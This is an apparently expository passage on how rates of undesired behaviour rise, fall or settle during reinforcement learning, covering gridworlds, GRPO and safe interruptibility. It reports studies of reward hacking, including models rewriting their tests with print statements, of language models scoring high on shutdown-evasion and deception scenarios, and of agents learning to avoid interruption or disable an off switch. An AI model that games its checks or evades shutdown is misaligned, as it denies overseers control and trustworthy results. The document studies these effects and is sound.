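# Transient and Converged Rates of Undesired Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning

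## How reinforcement learning changes behaviour over time

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts it so that high-scoring actions become more common. Undesired behaviour can come and go during training. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested saved copies of one language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on a fixed set of scenarios about evading shutdown, deceiving people and similar conduct. The model's answers showed such conduct on 46% of the scenarios at training step 200 and on 12% at the end. Someone who tested only one of these copies would have judged the training dangerous or harmless depending on which copy they chose. Deciding which judgement is right requires knowing why the rate changed, and so some knowledge of how the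 training works.

### A robot on an island

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) introduced a set of miniature worlds for studying safety, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells. In one of them, a robot has to cross an island to a goal cell without touching the water, which breaks it. Each *action* moves the robot one cell. The robot receives a *reward* of 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for every move. For illustration, we add a further penalty of 50 points for falling into the water. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each cell. A lookup table would be enough for a world this small, but the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes its adjustable numbers (the parameters) a little at a time.

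A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the current policy. Suppose the robot makes four. Two reach the goal, after 10 and 14 moves, and earn 40 and 36 points. The other two end in the water on the fourth move and earn −54 each. The average is −8. A rollout's *advantage* is its reward minus that average, so the two that reached the goal have advantages of 48 and 44, and the two that ended in the water have −46 each. A *training step* is one update of the policy using these results. The robot then makes new rollouts with the updated policy, and this cycle repeats for hundreds or even millions of steps.

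Engineers save copies of the policy, called *checkpoints*, at intervals during training. Anyone who has a checkpoint can test it later without training it further. Users do not always get the last checkpoint. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on a family of open language models, examined checkpoints every 40 to 100 steps and kept those that did best on its development tests. The checkpoints it kept all came from before the end of the run.

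Chance affects both the network's initial numbers and the moves the robot tries, among other things. A *seed* is the number that fixes this randomness, so comparing runs that differ only in their seed shows how much of a result is luck. Leike and colleagues trained each of their agents with 20 seeds, then removed the worst quarter of the runs because one of their algorithms was unstable. This makes the curves smoother but leaves out the runs in which learning went wrong.

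A robot that always took the action it currently rated best would never find out whether another was better, so it has to *explore* by trying other actions. An agent in a grid world starts with no training and often explores by mixing in random moves, most commonly through epsilon-greedy exploration. A language model explores by sampling each word from probabilities that its earlier training has already shaped. The untrained robot enters the water because it has no habits yet, whereas a language model starts with many habits, including some undesired ones.

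### Learning what each action is worth

Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each move it shifts the estimate towards the reward just received plus the best that the next situation seems to offer:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here r is the reward, s′ the new situation, α a step size between 0 and 1, and γ a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The policy is to take the action with the highest Q estimate in each cell.

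Suppose every estimate starts at zero and α is 0.1. The first time the robot steps off the shore at a given cell, it loses 51 points and the attempt ends, so the estimate for that step drops from 0 to −5.1. A second fall at the same place lowers it to about −9.7. Information about the goal spreads more slowly. Reaching the goal at first improves only the estimate for the move into the goal cell, then the estimates for the moves before it, and so on back along the path. Halfway through training, the estimates can therefore be good for one stretch of shore and worthless for another, and the rate of falls partly reflects how much shore the robot has yet to visit. With a neural network, each update also changes the estimates for similar-looking cells, which speeds up learning but occasionally makes some of those estimates wrong.

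### Raising the probability of what worked

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, builds them up from an update that, with the advantage as its score, has this form:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here, θ stands for the parameters, π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and A for the advantage. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. A positive advantage moves them in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. If every move in a rollout shares that rollout's advantage, every move on the robot's two dry crossings becomes a little more probable, and every move on the two wet ones a little less, including the three harmless moves before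 each fall.

The algorithm learns only from actions that the policy takes, so behaviour with a probability near zero is hard to strengthen and about as hard to weaken further. The advantage also depends on how a rollout's reward compares with the average, so a behaviour can become more common and then less common even if its reward stays the same. Suppose a trick always earns 0.5. While the average rollout earns 0.1, the trick has an advantage of 0.4 and becomes more common. Once honest work has raised the average to 0.9, the trick has an advantage of −0.4 and training suppresses it.

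The average has to come from somewhere. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard method for language models, estimates it with another network of about the same size as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes a whole group of answers to the same question (64 in that work) and each answer competes with the rest of its group:

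$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If one answer in a group of eight gets a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The success then has an advantage of about 2.6, and each failure about −0.4. If four of the eight had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of exactly 1. A rare success therefore gets a much larger advantage, whether the answer was right or the grader wrongly accepted it. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) aims to reduce this waste. In *Olmo 3*, the report on the model family from the opening contrast, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) still subtracted the group average but stopped dividing by the standard deviation, because the division inflates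 advantages on questions that are far too easy or far too hard. They also discarded groups whose rewards were all identical.

### From raw text to checkable rewards

Reinforcement learning is usually the last stage of training a language model. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection, up to 5.9 trillion word-pieces for Olmo 3. Shorter stages on selected material and long documents follow. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In *preference training*, it learns to favour the better of two answers; Ettinger and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) for this. For the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days, and all the later stages, including reinforcement learning, took about nine.

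*Tulu 3* named one form of this last stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR scores answers with a program instead of a reward model, the network used in earlier practice to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* used about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and in following exact instructions, and gave an answer 10 points if the program found it correct and zero otherwise. Later work added computer code, which a program can grade by running tests. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) describes GRPO as a dominant method for RLVR, though *Tulu 3* used PPO.

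The *Tulu 3* recipe also subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. Lambert notes that such penalties have become less common since the move to RLVR. Olmo 3 had none, so its training could more easily move behaviour away from where the earlier stages had left it. Olmo 3 also did not use RLVR alone, since about a fifth of its roughly 105,000 reinforcement-learning prompts were general chat, for which another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

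### When behaviour counts as undesired

The designers' intention, rather than anything in these algorithms, makes an action undesired. Leike and colleagues made the difference between intention and reward explicit by giving each grid world a hidden performance score. The agent learns only from the reward, while the performance score measures how well it does what the designers wanted. Behaviour is undesired if it lowers performance, regardless of its effect on the reward. How its rate changes over training depends heavily on whether it lowers the reward, raises it or leaves it unchanged.

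In the island environment, the reward penalises stepping into the water, so the rate of this behaviour should fall as the policy improves. Both agents that Leike and colleagues trained learned to cross the island, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. The rate may not reach zero, because continued exploration can keep causing accidents and a mistake that has become very rare gives the algorithm few examples to learn from.

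In other grid worlds, the undesired behaviour earns reward. A boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, and it can earn as much by moving back and forth over one tile as by sailing round the course. A gardening agent earns points for every tomato plant that looks watered, and it can make them all look watered by putting a bucket over its head. This is *reward hacking*, earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. The rate of such behaviour would be expected to rise once the agent discovers it, and then to stay high. Both agents ended with high reward and poor performance. Leike and colleagues explain that more training does not solve the problem, because an agent gains reward by becoming less clumsy but gains none by correcting a fault in the reward.

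Behaviour that the reward does not measure is harder to predict. In another grid world, a box stands between the agent and the goal. The agent is rewarded for reaching the goal and penalised for each move, but the designers also want the box to stay where it can be pushed back. The short route pushes the box somewhere it cannot be retrieved, and both agents learned to take that route because it used fewer moves and so earned more reward.

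Without such an indirect link, the reward does not consistently strengthen or weaken a trait, which may persist or fade. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports on language models that had acquired two preferences in earlier training, one for cheese and one for America. Reinforcement learning on benign prompts, with no reward against either preference, left the cheese preference at 90.0–99.7%, while the pro-America preference ended between 18.8% and 89.0%. Nobody could have predicted which preference would last just from knowing that the reward was neutral.

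The opening contrast mostly belongs with the cases where the reward ignores the behaviour. Alparslan and colleagues observe that rewards for correct mathematics and working code give little direct incentive for deception or self-preservation. The rate both rose and fell, though these checkable rewards gave no obvious reason for either change. The model that graded chat answers may have marked down talk of deception or self-preservation.

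### Four shapes of curve

One expects an *early spike and decline* in behaviour that the reward punishes, because the rate is high while the policy is poor and drops as the policy improves. A randomly initialised agent may show only the drop, since it behaves worst at the start. The rate for OLMo-3-7B-Think rose before it fell, and that rise needs a separate explanation.

A *late rise* fits behaviour that pays but that the policy has yet to discover, or is not yet skilled enough to carry out. *SimHack* (2026) defines the *onset* of hacking as the earliest step at which the share of hacking, H, reaches a chosen threshold τ:

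$$t_\tau = \min\{t : H_t \geq \tau\}$$

*SimHack* shows that a model that hacks more before reinforcement learning can take substantially longer to reach a 50% hacking rate than one that hacks less, because onset depends on the whole training recipe, including the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of rollouts. A low rate at an early checkpoint is therefore weak evidence about the rate at a later one.

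*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that a tendency to follow the grader's wishes increased from the early to the late checkpoints among four reinforcement-learning checkpoints from the lineage of OpenAI's o3, a large commercial model. The researchers fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on synthetic documents that set the grader's wishes against those of another authority, then measured whose wishes the copies followed in coding tasks. When the conflict was between two other authorities, the copies' preferences showed little trend. Four checkpoints are too few to show whether the increase had levelled off.

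*Decline and return* is the pattern most likely to mislead anyone who stops measuring early. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small language models write access to the function that tested their code. Many rollouts rewrote the tests from the first step, but the models' own solutions failed the new checks, so rewriting received little reward. After about step 10, honest attempts predominated, though they seldom succeeded on medium and hard problems. From about step 25, the models went back to rewriting the tests, now with print statements in place of real checks. This cruder method was more effective, and it dominated the rest of training. The pattern held across five seeds for both models. Someone who stopped measuring at step 25 would have classified the run as early spike and decline. The relation between reward and behaviour also changed midway, since inept rewriting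 went largely unrewarded and competent rewriting received full reward.

*Oscillation* can arise when the reward depends on the policy's recent behaviour. Leike and colleagues built a room with two boxes and an opponent that predicts the agent's choice from its past choices, then hides the reward in the box the agent is least likely to pick. An agent that favoured whichever box had recently held the reward would switch back and forth, because any consistent preference works against it. The solution is to choose at random. Repeatedly patching a grader against the latest exploit may cause similar oscillation. Many fluctuations in measured rates, however, come from small test sets. Alparslan and colleagues used 76 test items, so each item moves the measured rate by 1.3 percentage points, and a few borderline answers can make neighbouring checkpoints look different when the policy has barely changed.

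## What counts as transient and what counts as converged

A learner can take an undesired action because its policy favours that action or because exploration picked it at random. Let U(s) be the set of undesired actions in situation s, $\pi_t$ the policy at training step t, and $b_t$ the rule that actually picks the actions during training, exploration included. The *training rate* and the *policy rate* are then

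$$u^{\text{train}}_t = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b_t}\big[b_t(U\mid s)\big], \qquad u^{\text{policy}}_t = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \pi_t}\big[\pi_t(U\mid s)\big]$$

Here b(U | s) and π(U | s) are the total probabilities of choosing an undesired action in situation s, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the situations the learner meets when it follows the rule being measured. To measure the policy rate, a tester freezes the checkpoint from step t, switches off added exploration and counts how often the learner chooses an undesired action.

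Epsilon-greedy exploration follows the policy with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks any available action with equal chance. If m(s) is the share of available actions that are undesired, the training rate splits into a learned part and a random part:

$$u^{\text{train}}_t = \underbrace{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b_t}[\pi_t(U\mid s)]}_{\text{learned}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b_t}[m(s)]}_{\text{random}}$$

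When ε is 0.1 and the island robot moves from cells with water on one of their four sides, the random part is 2.5% of moves, whatever the policy has learned. The learned part is 18% if the policy still chooses the water 20% of the time, and zero once the policy has learned to avoid it. Over whole rollouts, the learned part can exceed the policy rate, because a random move may carry the robot to a stretch of shore that its policy would never visit and where it has not learned to avoid the water.

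A language model trained by RLVR usually explores only through sampling and has no ε to switch off. Its users normally receive sampled answers too, so the two rates are the same when the prompts and sampling settings are the same. A tester who always takes the most probable token is measuring a different policy.

With neural networks, the learned part also contains some accidental exploration. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that a single update changed the top-rated action in about 10% of situations for agents learning Atari games by deep Q-learning. The median guess of more than 50 practitioners had implied that a change this large would take 1,000 updates. These changes often provided enough exploration for the agents to learn well with ε at zero after the first 2% of training, and performance often collapsed when the researchers removed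 the changes as well. Because the policy of such an agent keeps changing between checkpoints, an average over neighbouring checkpoints gives a steadier policy rate than a single one.

### From an infinite run to a finite one

A rate $u_t$ converges to a value $u^*$ if, for every tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a step after which the rate stays within $\delta$ of $u^*$. For a random process such as training, this must hold with probability one. The difference $u_t - u^*$ is the transient part of the rate at step $t$. Runs with different seeds may converge to different limits, since the end state can depend on the path that training took.

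Nobody can observe such a limit, because any finite curve is compatible with any later behaviour. A usable version names a tolerance δ, a window of W steps and a set of conditions. The rate has converged at step T, in this finite sense, if

$$|u_t - u_T| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } t \text{ from } T \text{ to } T+W$$

while the tasks, the reward, the amount of exploration, the learning rate and the method of measurement stay the same. A proper report would read something like "4%, within 1 percentage point over 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate". The tolerance has to be wider than the sampling error of the test, which is a matter for statistics, and the window has to be long compared with the slowest change that anyone has reason to expect.

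The learning rate schedule affects whether a flat rate of undesired behaviour is evidence of convergence. Convergence proofs for Q-learning require step sizes whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum. The first condition lets the estimates move any distance, and the second makes the noise die out. A constant step size breaks the second condition, so noisy estimates keep fluctuating. A schedule that soon cuts the step size to zero stops every policy from changing, whether or not it has finished learning, so a flat rate of undesired behaviour at the end of such a schedule mostly reflects small updates.

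### Reward, policy and rate

Researchers use "converged" for at least three events: the reward stops rising, the policy stops changing, or the rate of some behaviour stops changing. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* that people commonly say an agent has converged when its learning curve levels off, which is a statement about reward.

Suppose the robot has two ten-move routes to its goal, and one crosses a flower bed that the designers want intact but left out of the reward. Both routes earn 40 points. A neural network might estimate their values at 40.1 and 39.9, and a small update could reverse the order. The policy rate of trampling then jumps from 0 to 100%, and perhaps back again, while the reward stays at 40.

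Something similar can happen to a language model that passes a programming test honestly in half its answers and by a trick in the other half. Every answer earns full reward, so under GRPO every advantage is zero and the rewards for this question favour neither method. The proportions can still drift, because updates from other questions change the same parameters.

Schaul and colleagues give a convenient measure of change in the policy itself, the probability that an update moves from some actions to others:

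$$\overline{W}(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\tfrac12\sum_a |\pi(a\mid s)-\pi'(a\mid s)|\Big]$$

In Pong, the policy still changed by about 5% per update late in training, when the score had stopped moving and play was arguably optimal. Most of the swaps were between actions that did different things, so actions with identical effects do not explain the change.

For a fixed set of situations, an update cannot change the rate of any behaviour by more than $\overline{W}$. If the policy stops changing completely and the conditions stay fixed, the rate and the expected reward are therefore constant. A constant rate does not imply that the policy has stopped changing. For example, if a robot alternates between two dry routes, its policy keeps changing while its rate of falls stays at zero. A small $\overline{W}$ does not guarantee a stable rate over many updates, because changes of 0.01 percentage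 points per update, all in the same direction, can take a behaviour's rate from 0 to 100% in 10,000 updates.

Abel and colleagues define two kinds of convergence for agents with finite memory. An agent's behaviour has converged when the number of internal states needed to reproduce its future actions can no longer fall. Its performance has converged when its expected reward changes only if its internal state changes. They prove that in standard settings, where the current situation contains everything relevant, an agent that settles on a fixed policy has converged in both ways. In more general environments, either kind of convergence can come first.

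### Plateaus, floors and moving targets

A long plateau can pass the finite test and still be transient. Take a policy that chooses between an honest action and a trick, where the trick earns Δ more reward and p is its probability. If a single parameter controls the choice and training follows the exact policy gradient with step size η, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Starting from p = 0.001, the trick takes about 1,013 units of time to reach half of all rollouts, where one unit is 1/(ηΔ). The rate stays below 1% for about 905 of those units. A tester using a window of 500 units and a tolerance of 1 percentage point would see the rate rise from 0.1% to 0.2% and record it as converged. This meets the definition, since the rate stayed within the tolerance for the stated window, but a reader who ignores the window will be badly misled. For behaviours that start out rare,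 it helps to set the tolerance as a ratio, because a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% is a warning that an absolute tolerance hides.

Constant exploration produces the opposite confusion, in which a converged rate is mistaken for a transient one. In the shore example, the training rate settles at 2.5% and the policy rate at zero, and both have converged. More training will not remove the remaining accidents, because that requires lowering ε, which changes the conditions.

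If engineers patch a grader at step 5,000, a rate that had converged under the old grader becomes the starting point of a new transient. In an environment that never stops changing, the rate may never converge to a limit, and the useful quantity is how long it takes to return to within tolerance after each change.

Two learners that adapt to each other create this situation on their own, since each is part of the other's environment. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even in simple games, such systems generally have no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium, a state in which no agent would gain by changing only its own policy. A rate that never converges may still have a long-run average. If it alternates between 0 and 100%, its average converges to 50%, although no checkpoint has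 that rate.

### Oscillation in constrained reinforcement learning

Averages are especially treacherous when designers put a limit on undesired events. In constrained reinforcement learning, each rollout has a reward and also a *cost*, such as the number of times a robot touches a hazard. The aim is the highest reward whose average cost, $J_C$, stays at or below a limit d. PPO-Lagrangian, a common method, adds a penalty weight λ to PPO and repeats the following loop:

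1. The current policy produces a batch of rollouts, and the program records their rewards and costs.
2. The program estimates the average cost $J_C$ and subtracts the limit d.
3. It adds a fraction of that difference to the weight, which may not go below zero: $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + K_I(J_C - d))$.
4. It combines the advantage for reward with the advantage for cost, $A_{\text{reward}} - \lambda A_{\text{cost}}$, and PPO updates the policy with the result.

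*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of violation. The price depends on accumulated past violations, so it lags. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised the rule in step 3 as what control engineers call integral control, whose typical fault is an oscillation in which the weight trails the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Their remedy adds two terms:

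$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P(J_C-d) + K_I\,I + K_D\,(\text{latest rise in } J_C)\big)$$

I is the running sum of past differences. The proportional term, with strength $K_P$, responds to the present violation, and the derivative term, with strength $K_D$, responds to a rising cost before it reaches the limit. The initials give PID control its name. In an invented example with a limit of 25, an accumulated weight of 1.0 at the start, $K_I$ = 0.01 and $K_P$ = 0.02, the same falling costs lead to these weights (leaving out the derivative term):

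| Average cost | Weight, integral term only | Weight, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 1.40 | 2.20 |
| 45 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 25 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 1.15 |

With the integral term alone, the weight peaks when the cost is already back at the limit. The high weight makes the policy too cautious, then falls while the cost is low, and the pursuit of reward raises the cost again. With the proportional term added, the weight is highest at the worst violation and starts to fall while the policy is still recovering. Mathematically, the proportional term damps the oscillation as friction damps a spring.

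If the weight returns to the same value after a full cycle without touching zero, its increases and decreases cancel, so the average cost over that cycle is exactly d. Averaging over the cycle would therefore make a run look fully compliant even if it violated the limit for much of the time. In the finite test, the window has to cover at least one full cycle, and the tolerance then determines whether the swings are acceptable.

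Stooke and colleagues tested the remedy on simulated robots. With a four-legged robot, the plain method's costs oscillated throughout training, and proportional control damped most of this oscillation while keeping reward high. Raising $K_I$ a hundredfold also removed the oscillation, but the weight then swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, which compared the methods on four tasks with five seeds each, also found large swings with PPO-Lagrangian and much smaller extremes with PID control, though it filtered out the most extreme data points.

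*Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between a PID version and a plain one, even after considerable tuning. In its car task, the 99th percentile of cost was 83 with PID and 64 without. *LOCU* (2026) reports that with several constraints at once, only a narrow range of settings followed the limits steadily. PID control is thus a good way to damp this oscillation when tuned for the task, but its use alone doesn't show that the oscillation is gone. The problem also occurs with language models. *RedRFT* (2025) trained a model to write prompts that provoke toxic answers while limiting gibberish, and a badly chosen learning rate for the weight made the weight oscillate severely.

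Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, deliberately allow violations of d during the transient, because enforcing d from the first step causes overshoot. Their limit starts at the untrained policy's actual cost and tightens smoothly towards d. They also estimate outside disturbances and correct for them. The combined method cut the rate of violations by up to 74%.

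There are proofs that the plain method converges to a policy within the limit, but they assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues observe that this implies that training may pass through many policies that violate the limit before it converges.

### A safety property defined in the limit

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, bases a safety property on the policy that an agent learns in the limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), presented the work as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building AI systems that do not resist correction. The risk is that an agent learns to avoid its operator's interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. On half of its trips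 outside it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. A trip is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody meant the shutdowns to be part of the task.

In their framework, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy with another one, such as "stop moving". Once someone has pressed the button, the interruption takes effect with probability $\beta_t$, which has to rise to 1 over time. It starts lower because an agent that is always interrupted in the same place may never explore beyond it. The learned policy is safely interruptible if, for any pattern of interruptions and any replacement policy, some such sequence $\beta_t$ gives

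$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{*}_t - V^{\pi}_t\big] = 0 \quad \text{with probability one}$$

$V^{*}_t$ is the expected future reward of the best policy from the situation reached at step t, and $V^{\pi}_t$ is the same quantity for the learned policy. Both are calculated as if no interruption would happen again. A weaker version requires only that the average gap between them go to zero.

Q-learning meets the definition, given enough exploration and suitable step sizes, because its update uses the best next action regardless of what the agent does next. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if it was forced, so interruptions affect its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong use a small example to prove that Sarsa doesn't meet the definition. In it, the best policy is worth 2 and an agent that avoids interruptions gets 1.8. The gap of 0.2 never shrinks, so avoiding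 interruption is a converged behaviour for Sarsa. Sarsa can be fixed by drawing the next action in the update from the agent's own policy instead of using the forced one.

The guarantee concerns reward, so it does not distinguish between two behaviours that earn the same amount. In the off-switch grid of Leike and colleagues, one tile has a 50% chance of freezing the agent for the rest of the episode unless the agent first presses a button that disables the switch. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the reward as 42 for an uninterrupted run that leaves the button alone and 38 for one that presses it. An agent that ignores interruptions leaves the button alone because pressing it takes four extra moves. If pressing the button took no extra moves, the policy that disables the switch would also satisfy the definition.

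The limit also comes with no deadline. Orseau and Armstrong extend the weaker version to an idealised agent that learns in any computable, deterministic environment, using $\beta_t = 1 - 1/\log(t+1)$. On that schedule, pressing the button works 90% of the time at around step 22,000 and 99% at around step 10⁴³. Q-learning permits a faster schedule based on visits to each situation, which can reach 99% after 10,000 visits. They left open whether still faster schedules would preserve the guarantee. By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the operators' ability to stop an agent safely at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the mechanism.

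Experiments may also not meet the theorem's conditions. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) proved that a version of Sarsa they call Virtual Sarsa ignores interruptions in the limit. The proof relies on shrinking step sizes, which made learning in the off-switch grid extremely slow, so they used a constant step size of 0.1. Most final policies left the switch alone, but individual runs fluctuated between disabling it and leaving it, which they attributed to the constant step size. The algorithms that left the off switch alone also ignored the interference from a bottle of whisky, and walked into it even though it made their later moves mostly random.

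El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced the limit with a condition on every update. The distribution of the next estimate, given the current estimates, the situation and the action, must not depend on whether interruptions occur. The agents must also keep exploring. These requirements suit learners that may never converge, such as two self-driving cars whose owners sometimes brake. But interruptions can still make some situations more common than others, and so favour one equilibrium over another.

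These results mostly concern agents that keep a table of action values. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust the policy directly can easily be made safely interruptible. Such methods include PPO and GRPO, which are used to train language models. Langlois and Everitt tested an early one, REINFORCE, on a small task that favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. REINFORCE behaved differently from every other algorithm they had analysed, and they left describing its behaviour precisely to future work.

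## Undesired actions caused by random exploration

An untrained agent has no reason to prefer one action over another, so its early rate of undesired actions is close to their share of the available actions. Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, a software version of a standard textbook exercise, is small enough that one can count the undesired actions. The agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid 4 cells high and 12 wide and has to reach the bottom right. The ten cells between these corners are a cliff. The agent can move up, down, left or right. It loses 1 point for each move, except that it loses 100 for moving onto the cliff, which also returns it to the start without ending the attempt.

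The agent can stand in 37 cells, which gives 148 combinations of cell and move. Eleven of these (7.4%) lead off the cliff: moving right from the start, and moving down from any of the ten cells just above the cliff. An agent that moves completely at random falls more often than that, on about 9% of its moves, because every fall returns it to the start, where one of the four moves leads off the cliff.

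An untrained neural network arbitrarily favours some actions over others, so depending on the seed, it may head for the cliff or never go near it. Averaged over many seeds, though, the probability of choosing any given action in a given cell should be close to one in four.

This blind phase is short for a learner that keeps its estimates in a table. If every estimate starts at zero and the step size is 0.1, the first fall from a cell lowers the estimate for the move that caused it to about −10. The best move from a cell next to the cliff is worth between −2 and −13, so the policy avoids the cliff at that cell after one or two falls. Later falls from that cell come from exploration.

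### The same path at three levels of randomness

Q-learning settles on the shortest route, which goes one cell up, eleven to the right along the edge, and one down. At eleven points on this route, one wrong move ends in a fall. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, a quarter of the random moves made there go over the cliff, so the chance of falling at each point is ε/4. The chance of at least one fall during a crossing is

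$$1-\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\right)^{11}$$

| ε | Chance of a fall at each risky point | Crossings with a fall | Learned path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5% | about 24% | along the edge |
| 0.01 | 0.25% | about 2.7% | along the edge |
| 0 | 0 | none | along the edge |

These figures exclude the effect of detours. A random move can also take the agent upwards or back the way it came, which changes how many risky points it passes.

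The three agents have learned the same thing. Their policy rate is zero in every row, and only their training rate differs.

### Softmax sampling and entropy bonuses

Epsilon-greedy exploration takes no account of how bad an action is. A random move is as likely to go over the cliff as to go harmlessly upwards. *Softmax sampling*, also called Boltzmann exploration, makes the probability of each action depend on its estimated value:

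$$b(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\kappa}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\kappa}}$$

The number κ is the *temperature*. At a high temperature all actions are almost equally likely, and at a temperature near zero the agent nearly always takes the best one. In the edge cell seven moves from the goal, the correct estimates are −7 for moving right, −9 for moving up or left, and −113 for moving down. At a temperature of 10, the agent makes the best move only 38% of the time, but it steps off the cliff only about once in 100,000 visits. This protection depends on learned estimates. While the estimates are all still zero, softmax sampling picks the cliff one time in four.

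Policy-gradient methods usually explore by sampling from the policy itself, so they stop exploring if the policy settles on one action too early. An *entropy bonus* works against this by adding κH to the quantity that training maximises, where H is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the policy is:

$$H=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

The entropy H is zero if the policy always makes the same move and about 1.39 if all four moves are equally likely. For a single choice between actions of known value, the policy that maximises expected value plus κH is the softmax policy at temperature κ. An entropy bonus that never fades therefore leaves some probability on every action, including the bad ones. Because this randomness is part of the policy, it raises the policy rate as well as the training rate, and a tester cannot remove it by setting ε to zero.

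Leike and colleagues found that A2C, the policy-gradient agent in their gridworld experiments, was particularly sensitive to the weight of this bonus. Occasional collapses of entropy also made the agent unstable. In several gridworlds, including the island, they lowered the weight steadily to 0 or 0.01 over the first 500,000 moves. This produced policies that were less random and earned more reward.

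### A learner that counts its own mistakes

When ε is 0.1, an agent at the edge of the cliff has a 1 in 40 chance of randomly stepping off with each action. Sarsa's value estimates include these falls, while Q-learning's do not. Allen (2019) explains in the lecture slides *Solving MDPs & Reinforcement Learning* that Sarsa therefore gives the edge cells lower values than they would have under a policy that never steps off, and so learns a safer path further from the cliff.

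Walking one row higher adds two moves and removes ten of the eleven risky squares, so the agent can fall only from the start or, rarely, after two wrong moves in a row. A fall from the edge loses the agent about 106 points on average, including the moves needed to cover the same ground again. At ε = 0.1, the agent therefore loses between 25 and 30 points per crossing to falls from those ten squares, far more than the two points it loses by taking the longer route. The two routes become about equally good when ε is 0.0075. Below that, the edge is the better route even for an agent that takes its own randomness into account.

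The two methods converge to the same path if ε becomes small enough and the agent keeps learning for long enough afterwards. Sarsa may take longer because, as Allen notes, it first has to correct the pessimistic estimates it formed while ε was high. Until then, the safety comparison depends on when someone makes it. The Sarsa agent falls much less often and earns more reward during training at ε = 0.1, but neither agent falls when exploration is switched off.

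Q-learning ignores only the randomness that the agent itself adds. Gymnasium also offers a slippery version of the cliff, in which the player sometimes moves at right angles to the intended direction. These slips are part of the environment, so both methods would learn to allow for them, and setting ε to zero would not remove them.

### Letting the randomness fade

If constant exploration causes accidents forever and no exploration leaves the agent ignorant, the obvious compromise is to explore less and less. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, worked out how slowly the randomness has to fade. They call a way of exploring *GLIE*, short for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", if it meets two conditions:

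1. The agent tries every action infinitely often in every situation that it visits infinitely often.
2. In the limit, it takes the action with the highest estimate with probability one.

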